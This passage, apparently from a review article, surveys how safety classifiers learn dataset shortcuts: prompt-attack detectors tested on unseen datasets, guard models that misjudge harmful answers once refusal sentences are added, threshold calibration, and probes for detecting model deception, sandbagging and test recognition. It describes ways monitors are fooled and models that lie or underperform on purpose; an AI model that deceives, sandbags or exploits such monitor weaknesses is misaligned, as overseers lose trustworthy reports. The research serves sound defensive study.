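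| Classifier | Attacks caught, familiar datasets | Attacks caught, unseen datasets | False alarms, familiar datasets | False alarms, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 61.8% | 39.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The random forest's only input is which words and punctuation marks a prompt contains, yet it had an AUC of 0.99 on the familiar datasets. DeBERTa, a modestly sized language model, still caught most attacks on the unseen datasets but raised about seven times as many false alarms.

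Zizzo and colleagues offer two interpretations. Public datasets may already represent attacks well, in which case classifiers that need little compute are good enough. Or the datasets may be too narrow to show the advantages of larger defences that use a language model as a judge. The random forest's score seems to support the second interpretation, since a list of words is weak evidence of what someone is asking for. But some of those words are probably genuine signs of harm, which would explain why the random forest's AUC was still 0.951 on the unseen datasets.

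### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, measured the difference between familiar and unseen data more systematically. Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Merging two datasets from similar password-guessing games leaves 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both, although attacks make up more than 90% of the prompts in two of those six.

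The main classifier was a logistic-regression probe that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin trained it once for each dataset, leaving that dataset out. For datasets D₁ to D_K, the result for dataset i is

LODO_i = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and the metric is accuracy or another score on Dᵢ. LODO stands for leave-one-dataset-out, a form of the leave-one-source-out test. An AUC needs examples of both classes, which most of these datasets lack, so Fomin pooled the predictions for all the left-out datasets before calculating it.

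| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in which the benign prompt scored higher than the attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Cross-validation was also a poor guide for choosing between models. Llama's probe ranked last of the four in cross-validation, but on unseen datasets it was nearly as good as Gemma's and much better than the two Qwen probes.

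The results also varied a lot between datasets. Llama's probe detected 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench when Fomin left that dataset out, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both consist mainly of direct harmful requests. Llama's probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

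Results on Enron, a collection of ordinary office emails, suggest how a source cue can cause such errors. Llama's probe classified 99.2% of Enron emails correctly when its training data included other Enron emails, but flagged 17.4% as attacks when Enron was left out. The remaining training data included two attack datasets with instructions hidden in emails, so the probe had probably learned to treat the email format as a sign of an attack.

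The pooled AUC may exaggerate the problem somewhat. It compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best cut-off for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so the scales did differ. But the test was also lenient, because 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, had exact copies in other datasets. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, the pooled AUC fell by another 2.8 points. Accuracy on harmful requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6%, since classifiers tested on HarmBench could no longer train on AdvBench, or the reverse.

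### Which features depend on one dataset

A large gap may arise because the unseen attacks are new kinds of attack, so it doesn't show that the probe recognises datasets. To look for shortcuts more directly, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all zero for any given piece of text. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single recognisable concept, such as role-play or explosives, which individual activations rarely do.

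The classifier mentioned earlier, which identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, used these features. A classifier using the ordinary activations reached 89.1%, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so the dataset was easy to identify from either.

Fomin then trained an attack classifier on the features and measured how far each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j with all the data, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, the feature's *retention* is

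r_j = minᵢ (w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j)

A feature has a retention near 1 if its weight barely changes when a dataset is left out of training. If the weight falls from 2 to 0.06, the retention is 0.03. A negative retention means the weight changed sign, so a feature that had counted towards "attack" now counts against it.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 were for Gemma (44%). The cut-off is arbitrary, and Llama's share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about equally often in attacks and benign prompts. The other six were clearly more common in attacks, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look useful.

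Retention measures how much a feature depends on one dataset, so a feature with low retention may still be related to harm. Six of the shortcut features depended mainly on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt telling the chatbot to keep the password secret, so a feature that responds to those instructions would identify the dataset and its label perfectly. But almost no other dataset in the pool contains such attempts, so a feature that detected the attempts themselves would also lose its weight without Mosscap. Someone has to inspect the feature to decide whether that dependence is a fault.

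### Seven corrections that failed

Fomin tried seven ways to improve the results on unseen datasets:

| Correction | Change in overall result, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give each dataset's prompts a weight of one over the dataset's size | −1.0 |
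| Use one over the square root of the size instead | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The weighting methods were unlikely to work because they can't add the missing cases, such as benign prompts written in the style of an attack dataset.

Removing the 16 directions did more harm than removing 16 random ones, which changed the result by only 0.02 points on average. The effect varied greatly by dataset, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email attacks, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the directions for recognising datasets partly overlap with those for recognising attacks. Some overlap is unavoidable in a pool like this, since anything that separates attacks from benign prompts also helps to tell an attack dataset from a benign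 one. Removing the directions that identify datasets therefore also removes some of the information that distinguishes attacks from benign prompts.

### Evidence that nesting is not the whole cause

The gap also appears on datasets that contain both classes, so single-class datasets can't be the whole problem. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points on five such datasets, even after excluding one in which 95% of the prompts are attacks. On jayavibhav, which is split almost evenly between the classes, accuracy was 94.5% with training data from the same dataset and 69.1% without it.

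Differences in labelling could explain some of this. One dataset may count any attempt to override instructions as malicious, while another requires a harmful goal. A classifier trained on part of a dataset learns that dataset's rule. A mixed dataset can also have internal shortcuts, especially if it was made by merging single-class collections. Counting labels by dataset would not reveal these shortcuts.

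Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features also barely changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and uses retention only for diagnosis and for explaining individual predictions. The study shows convincingly that ordinary test scores were too high and that the source dataset was easy to identify. It does not establish how much of the lost performance came from relying on the source and how much came from new attacks or different definitions of an attack.

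### Refusal wording in guard models

It is easier to test whether a classifier uses a cue if you can add the cue to a text without changing anything else. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues did this with guard models that judge a chatbot's answers. They first counted the labels of answers to harmful prompts in two training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train:

| Type of answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
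|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All the refusals in WildGuardMix are harmless, and so are 99.4% of those in GR-Train. A guard trained on this data can learn to treat an answer as safe because it contains refusal wording, even when the answer also contains harmful content.

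To test this, they took 282 harmful answers and added three refusal sentences to each, one at a time, leaving the harmful content in place. They counted a failure if the guard had recognised the original answer as harmful but changed its verdict for at least one of the three sentences. As a control, they repeated this with three sentences that did not express a refusal.

| Guard model | Training data | Failures with a refusal sentence | Failures with a control sentence |
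|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
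| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard recognised only 67.4% of the harmful answers before the refusal sentences were added, so the sentences made it miss more than half of the harmful answers it had caught. Given the control, this is strong evidence that the guard uses the cue, and an attacker could exploit this failure in deployment.

Mistaking the whole answer for a refusal can explain only some of the changes in the guards' harm labels. WildGuard also classifies whether an answer is a refusal, and that label changed in only 61.6% of the cases where its harm label changed. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the figure was 18.6%.

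#### How far the source is responsible

Developers often get harmless answers from a safety-trained model, which tends to refuse, and harmful ones from a model without safety training. Refusal wording is then a source cue, because it partly identifies which model wrote the answer. But it would still predict the harmless label if a single model wrote every answer. Nearly all of that model's refusals would be harmless, because a model that refuses seldom goes on to give harmful help.

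Feng and colleagues added refusals but no other habits of the safety-trained models, such as their layout or favourite phrases, and they did not count how many of each model's answers had each label. Their experiment therefore shows that guards use a cue tied to the label, but not that they recognise which model wrote an answer. Using separate models for the two classes probably made the cue stronger. Apart from that, the problem is closer to the one caused by the word "never" in the natural language inference data, which predicted the label within a single source.

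Aegis2, the dataset used to train the two most resistant guards, is designed differently. It includes 5,200 safe answers written by the language model Gemma-2-27B. Some refuse outright, while others explain the danger, suggest an alternative or change the subject. A guard can't recognise all of these by refusal wording, so it should be more likely to learn from the content.

The comparison with Aegis2 is only suggestive, since the guards also differ in size, base model and training method. The added answers create a new asymmetry because they all come from Gemma and are all labeled safe. A guard could learn that anything in Gemma's style is safe, and the refusal test would not detect this.

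Feng and colleagues also found a way to fix this without retraining. They identified the attention heads and neurons responsible for the error, at most 8.6% of those in the network, and switched them off. To find them, they used up to 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had caused a guard to err, along with normal answers to preserve the guard's other behaviour. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the usual measure of accuracy hardly changed. Fomin's attempt to remove shortcut features was far less effective, probably because it had no examples that differed only in the unwanted cue. Researchers could make such examples for refusal wording by adding a sentence, but rewriting a prompt as if it came from another dataset is harder.

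### Setting the threshold on real traffic

A deployed classifier needs a threshold, a score above which it blocks a prompt. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied how this threshold depends on the data used to set it. (AUROC is another name for AUC.) They tested five detectors on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. Four of the detectors use a language model's internal signals, and a simpler one flags text to which the model assigns low probability.

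Developers can set the threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms, α. They score a set of benign prompts, C, and take

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in C

With 200 prompts and α = 5%, the threshold falls just below the ten highest scores. Tehabsim and colleagues first used 200 prompts from the instruction collection Dolly. They then measured false alarms on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. For a linear probe, the results were:

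| Chat model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe raised between two and four times as many false alarms as intended. With so few calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but the observed rates were higher. Setting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts brought false alarms close to 5%, but the probe then missed many more attacks. The high detection rates with the Dolly threshold had depended on blocking a large share of ordinary users.

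One cause is a source effect. The probe's benign training examples included 300 prompts from Dolly, so it probably gave other Dolly prompts especially low scores. Those scores produced a low threshold, which many real users' prompts exceeded. This can't be the only cause, because the detector based on improbable text has no training examples of this kind and still had a false-alarm rate of 12% to 17% on ToxicChat. Real users' prompts are also less tidy than Dolly's, which can cause false alarms regardless of a detector's training.

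#### High AUC and few attacks caught

A high AUC is weak evidence of how many attacks a detector will catch, even when its threshold is set on realistic data. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of benign prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of benign prompts catches no attacks.

The MTK detector compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3, its AUC was 0.918 for a family of attacks that attach extra text to a harmful request, but it caught only 0.2% of them when false alarms were limited to 5%. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of these attacks with 5.4% false alarms and all of them with 7.6%. With false alarms held near 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught an average of more than 41.6% of attacks across the twelve families, although the best average AUC was 0.962.

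Tehabsim and colleagues also compared 850 harmful requests with and without the extra text. On Llama-2, MTK detected 93.5% of the plain requests and 11.2% of the same requests with the text attached. On Llama-3, it detected 96.9% and 0.7%. The requests were identical, so the form of the prompt must have caused the difference.

#### Changing the harmful examples

MTK's reference bank has 800 benign prompts from three collections and 800 harmful ones from three others. To test how much the choice of harmful prompts mattered, the researchers replaced 200 of them with either more prompts from the same harmful collection or new prompts resembling the attacks that MTK had missed. They reset the threshold each time. Each cell below gives the share of the previously missed attacks that were caught, followed by the average share caught for the other eleven families.

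| Chat model | Original bank | More from the same collection | Prompts resembling the missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% / 61% | 0% / 56% | 71% / 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 79% | 0.2% / 79% | 100% / 73% |
| Mistral | 44% / 47% | 36% / 42% | 32% / 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% / 56% | 1% / 56% | 100% / 49% |

Adding more prompts from the same source did not help. Adding prompts in the style of the missed attacks fixed the problem on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but detection of the other families fell by about six or seven points. On Mistral, the new prompts made detection worse for every group. The detector had evidently learned much about the form of its harmful examples, so adding a source does not reliably help it recognize harm more generally.

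Small irregularities in a source can also affect the scores. A few entries in the harmful collection had formatting errors, and three of these were in the bank for Llama-2. Across 50 random versions of that bank, the AUC for the attacks with extra text tended to rise with the number of faulty entries (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the faulty entries with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUC, while replacing ordinary entries had much less effect. Tehabsim and colleagues showed this only on Llama-2, and the faulty entries mainly changed the ranking of prompts, not the number of attacks caught at the 5% budget.

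## Detectors of deception and sandbagging trained on manufactured examples

People attack chatbots every day, so developers of guard models can collect real attacks. Clear natural examples of a language model lying on purpose are much harder to find. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Researchers who build detectors of *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, have the same shortage of examples.

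Developers therefore manufacture the positive examples and usually take the negatives from ordinary or explicitly honest behaviour. Each way of making positives adds its own source cues:

| Way of making positives | What else separates them from the negatives |
|---|---|
| Instruct the model to lie or underperform | The instruction, and obedience to it |
| Give the model a role with a motive to lie | The style of fiction |
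| Fine-tune a model to lie or underperform | Traces of the fine-tuning |
| Use another model's transcripts | The other model's style |

Some of these positives may not be deception. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, in which a secret-service agent has a motive to hide a security breach from the President. The model's answer described the agent's posture and gaze, as a novel would, so the model was probably writing fiction rather than trying to fool anyone. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only an automatic response to the name. A probe that detects all such examples could still miss a real attempt to mislead.

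### One deception probe, step by step

Many later studies copy or test a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build it:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it twice as the model's answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. The model doesn't write the statement itself, so the text is off-policy.
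3. Record the model's activations at one layer for every token of the answer except the last five.
4. Train a logistic regression on these activations to predict which instruction came before the answer.

To score a new answer of T tokens, the probe averages over them:

score = (1/T) Σₜ w · hₜ

Here hₜ is the activation at token t and w is the vector of regression weights. The threshold should let the probe flag about 1% of ordinary answers to Alpaca prompts.

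Leaving out the last five tokens stops the probe from learning whether the statement is true. For example, at "The blue whale is the", the model hasn't yet reached "largest" or "smallest". The design also removes many source cues, since both classes contain the same answers. But the instruction still predicts the label perfectly, and none of the text the probe is trained on is a lie. The probe could learn to detect an intention to deceive, the word "deceptive" earlier in the text, or role-playing as a dishonest character.

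The original tests used answers the model wrote itself, in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. The probe achieved AUCs above 0.96 and reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the published code had set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

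Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of the probe on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive. But the instruction is the only difference between the classes, so its wording should matter most even if the probes detect only the instruction.

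The researchers then tested the standard probe on ten datasets of on-policy answers. Its average AUC was 0.689, with results ranging from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.984. It scored 0.518 on a sandbagging dataset. Training with instructions for a particular kind of deception, such as lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797, but only when the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

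The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction. *Position* (2026) describes similar false alarms when a model was openly sarcastic, recited a line as an actor, or translated someone else's deceptive sentence.

### Separating the lie from the instruction

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether such probes depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this form the data is nested, because the system prompt reveals which answers are false. They then placed both answers to each question after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer predicted the label.

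The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column comes from a separate test of obedience, in which the correct answer always breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

| Contrast in the probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
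| Honest or dishonest instruction (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or deceptive instruction, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role with a motive for honesty or deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Truthful or dishonest reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True or false statement in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True or false answer, sometimes against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

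The probes in the first three rows were trained on data in which the prompt or role differed between the classes, and all three did worse when both answers followed the same prompt. The training data for the other three had no such cue, and their performance barely changed. This is good evidence that some probes use the prompt as a shortcut.

But the prompt can't be the only shortcut, because a probe that relied on it alone would score about 0.5 once the prompts were the same, not 0.328. Giving both answers the character's prompt also makes the true answer disobedient and improbable, since a flat-earther should deny that the Earth is round. The obedience test isolates the first of these changes. The first five probes all tended to rate the wrong but obedient answer as more honest. Even the probe in the fourth row, whose training data used the same prompt for both classes, scored only 0.032.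 The dishonest replies in that data contradict information in the system prompt, so disobedience and dishonesty may occur together there too.

How serious these errors are depends partly on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count as a lie any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs, even when the model is openly playing a character. Someone who wants to detect only intent to mislead might not want the probe to flag a flat-earther character. The obedience test is less ambiguous, because the probe should still be able to identify the correct sum.

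### From instructed lies to other lies

Most lies that worry developers would come without an instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares detectors trained on a model's own responses with detectors trained on off-policy responses. On instructed deception, AUCs were between 0.90 and 1.00. On deception without an added instruction, they were much lower:

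| Size of model | Detector trained on the model's own responses | Detector trained off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Training on the model's own responses helped, particularly for the larger model, but didn't close the gap. Some of those responses also followed an instruction to deceive, so a detector could still have learned to recognise the instruction's effects.

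Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 13 models they had fine-tuned to hide something. One model, for example, chooses feminine word forms when translating a user's diary entry into French but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The models state the hidden knowledge in their written reasoning, which is some evidence that the denials are lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) of 0.85 on a varied set of prompted lies, but 0.52 on the fine-tuned models, barely better than guessing. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

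Fine-tuning seems to explain the follow-up probe's drop, but not the first probe's. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the same denials about gender, the follow-up probe scored 0.85. The first probe still scored 0.50, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. Part of the first probe's problem was its threshold, which was set on ordinary Alpaca answers and didn't fit the new data. Its median AUC on the fine-tuned models was still 0.75, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly often.

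#### Different kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, contains six settings for testing lie detectors. In one, the model lies because an instruction tells it to. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses three others to test whether a probe has learned more than the lies it trained on:

- The model claims not to know an answer after the user mentions a harmful purpose.
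- The model gives such a user a different multiple-choice answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.
- The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself, in a "convincing game".

According to Cooney and colleagues, the benchmark's creators found balanced accuracy near chance in many settings, both for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes and for a classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions. But performance varied greatly by setting, and the AUC of 0.984 in Natarajan and colleagues' tests came from the convincing game.

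Some low scores may be due to wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama 3.3 70B examples in the multiple-choice setting. It disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If all the disputed labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77. High scores can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues tried a variant of the convincing game in which a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. It was so hard to convince Gemini otherwise that they thought the prompt had changed its beliefs, in which case its answers weren't lies.

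### Sandbagging probes

A model told to do badly may fail in an unusual way. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B favoured particular positions in the list of options, choosing E or F for 58% of its answers. A detector trained on such examples could work well by detecting only the favoured positions, and would then miss a model that spread its mistakes more naturally.

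Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made models of that more natural kind. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the weaker Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a password, so its mistakes resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. A separate team then had to identify two sandbagging models among five. Some of the harmless models had also been fine-tuned, so the team could not succeed just by detecting fine-tuning.

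Deception probes based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tasks, even though the probes were trained on instructed dishonesty and the model had no such instruction. But they also gave false positives when a model used many double negatives, a harmless habit that Taylor and colleagues had trained into one honest model and one sandbagging model. The team classifying the models didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and in the first phase it classified only one of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions.

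### When manufactured examples transfer

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found better transfer in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and the user always asked about that fact. For instructed deception, the system prompt also included an instruction on whether to be honest. For spontaneous deception, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and an AI judge labelled the answers.

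| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% | 0.918 |

The probe trained on instructed deception scored only about four percentage points lower than the one trained on spontaneous deception. The spontaneous scenarios apparently didn't reveal the labels, since a probe that read only the end of the prompt, before the answer began, was right just 53% of the time. The probe must therefore have used something in the model's response. Steering also supports this. When Luikham added the difference between deceptive and honest activations from the instructed data to the model's activations on spontaneous prompts, the judge's average score for fabrication rose from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100.

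The 89.3% figure is somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the combination of token positions that worked best. Transfer also failed when the probe was used to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly identified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of omissions, compared with 92.5% and 77.1% after training on spontaneous ones.

A likely reason for the good overall transfer is that both kinds of data had the same layout, which left fewer source cues to learn. von Klinski and colleagues' probe, in the last row of their table, was also trained on manufactured data. Its training set included system prompts that demanded a wrong answer, followed by both true and false answers, so neither the prompt nor obedience to it predicted the label. The probe transferred from simple facts to all 15 characters, with an AUC of at least 0.900 for all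 three models. Contrasts like these are especially useful because lying was among the weakest features in the contests described earlier.

More varied instructions alone may not help. Cooney and colleagues also trained probes on Natarajan and colleagues' wider range of deceptive instructions, and median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple deception might work on strategic deception, but argue that nobody can confirm this without some clearly labelled strategic examples to test on.

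### Probes for recognising a test

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Researchers have therefore trained probes to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's activations. The test prompts often come from benchmarks and the deployment prompts from chat logs, so a probe may only learn to detect the multiple-choice format of benchmark questions.

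Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format using Llama-3.1-8B. The standard training set contrasted benchmark questions with ordinary chat prompts of similar length. For the missing combinations, Devbunova had another model rewrite chat prompts as benchmark questions and used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, as conversational test prompts. A second probe trained on all four groups. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests:

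| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output depended almost entirely on the prompt's format. Rewriting chat prompts in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

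Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the real distinction between testing and deployment. The evidence for this is weaker, because all the deployment prompts still came originally from one chat collection, ShareGPT, and all the test prompts came from benchmarks. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little sign that anyone is testing the model, so a probe that classifies every such line as a test has probably learned to recognise MuTual. When Devbunova tried prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not in the training data, both probes classified all of them as deployment.

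*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found the same weakness in the data used to score these probes. A prompt's surface form largely predicts whether it is a test, and a direction in the activations that should contain no information about testing still recovered much of each published score.

Matching the training prompts removes some of these cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task, style, length and topic, but one mentions a test and the other presents the task as a user's request. The four datasets used to evaluate the probe include real chats from WildChat and maths problems from GSM8K, so format could still affect the scores. The test prompts in the pairs also contain explicit wording that a realistic test would leave out.

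Real deployment records allow a closer comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected records of staff at the UK's AI Security Institute using the coding agent Claude Code in their own work. Real tasks let researchers check whether a model recognises a test by the task or by the artificial environment around it. The task may always be a clue that the model is being tested, because some dangerous situations that researchers want to test rarely occur in current deployments.

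## Behaviours taught by separate instruction datasets, and how they are traced

Developers teach a chatbot many behaviours besides refusing and complying, such as writing code, solving maths problems, correcting a user's mistakes, comforting someone who is upset and saying who made it. They usually collect a separate dataset for each behaviour. They then fine-tune the model on a mixture of these datasets. Each dataset supplies the positive examples of its own behaviour, and the rest of the mixture serves as the negatives, though nobody chose it for that purpose.

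Suppose dataset k makes up a share π_k of the mixture, and a fraction P(s | k) of its prompts carry some cue s. The chance that a prompt with the cue came from dataset k is

P(k | s) = π_k P(s | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ P(s | j)

where the sum runs over all the datasets. If a dataset supplies only 1% of the prompts, and a certain layout appears in half of them but in 0.1% of all other prompts, this gives 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or 83%. Even a small dataset can dominate a cue, and a model that sees the cue then has good statistical reason to produce that dataset's behaviour.

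*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same problem in causal terms. The way people curate a dataset is a common cause of both the behaviour they want and another they didn't intend.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, named the problem after the separate "chunks" of data that developers combine after pretraining. They point out that ordinary classification usually has a well-defined correct label, whereas post-training data shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely shows where it should stop.

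One of their examples is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model clearly got the sum right, but something about the question triggered a habit of correcting people.

### Misplaced habits in Tülu 3

Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check which data taught Haiku this habit. Murray and colleagues therefore turned to Tülu 3, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Llama 3.1. Ai2 released all of the model's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples.

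| Cue in the prompt | Misplaced behaviour | What the training data contains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code that nobody asked for | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| LaTeX, a notation for formulas | Writes Python code and invents its output | LaTeX in 23% of one maths dataset's prompts and 0.07% of the others'; Python's sympy library in 65% of the first dataset's answers |
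| The layout of data-extraction tasks | Gives one-word answers to reasoning questions | Extraction tasks that ask for "YES" or "No" |
| "When did X invent Y?" | Denies true inventions | About 250 questions about false inventions, each with a correction |
| A maths problem in two parts | Ends with "I hope it is correct" | Over 100,000 examples of the pattern, with the phrase in 93% of answers to such problems |
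| A question about who made an AI model | Credits Ai2 with other companies' models | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity |

These counts are correlations, which can be very strong. For example, finding LaTeX in a maths prompt multiplies the odds that the prompt came from the first maths dataset by about 330. But the counts don't show that the trained model uses the cue.

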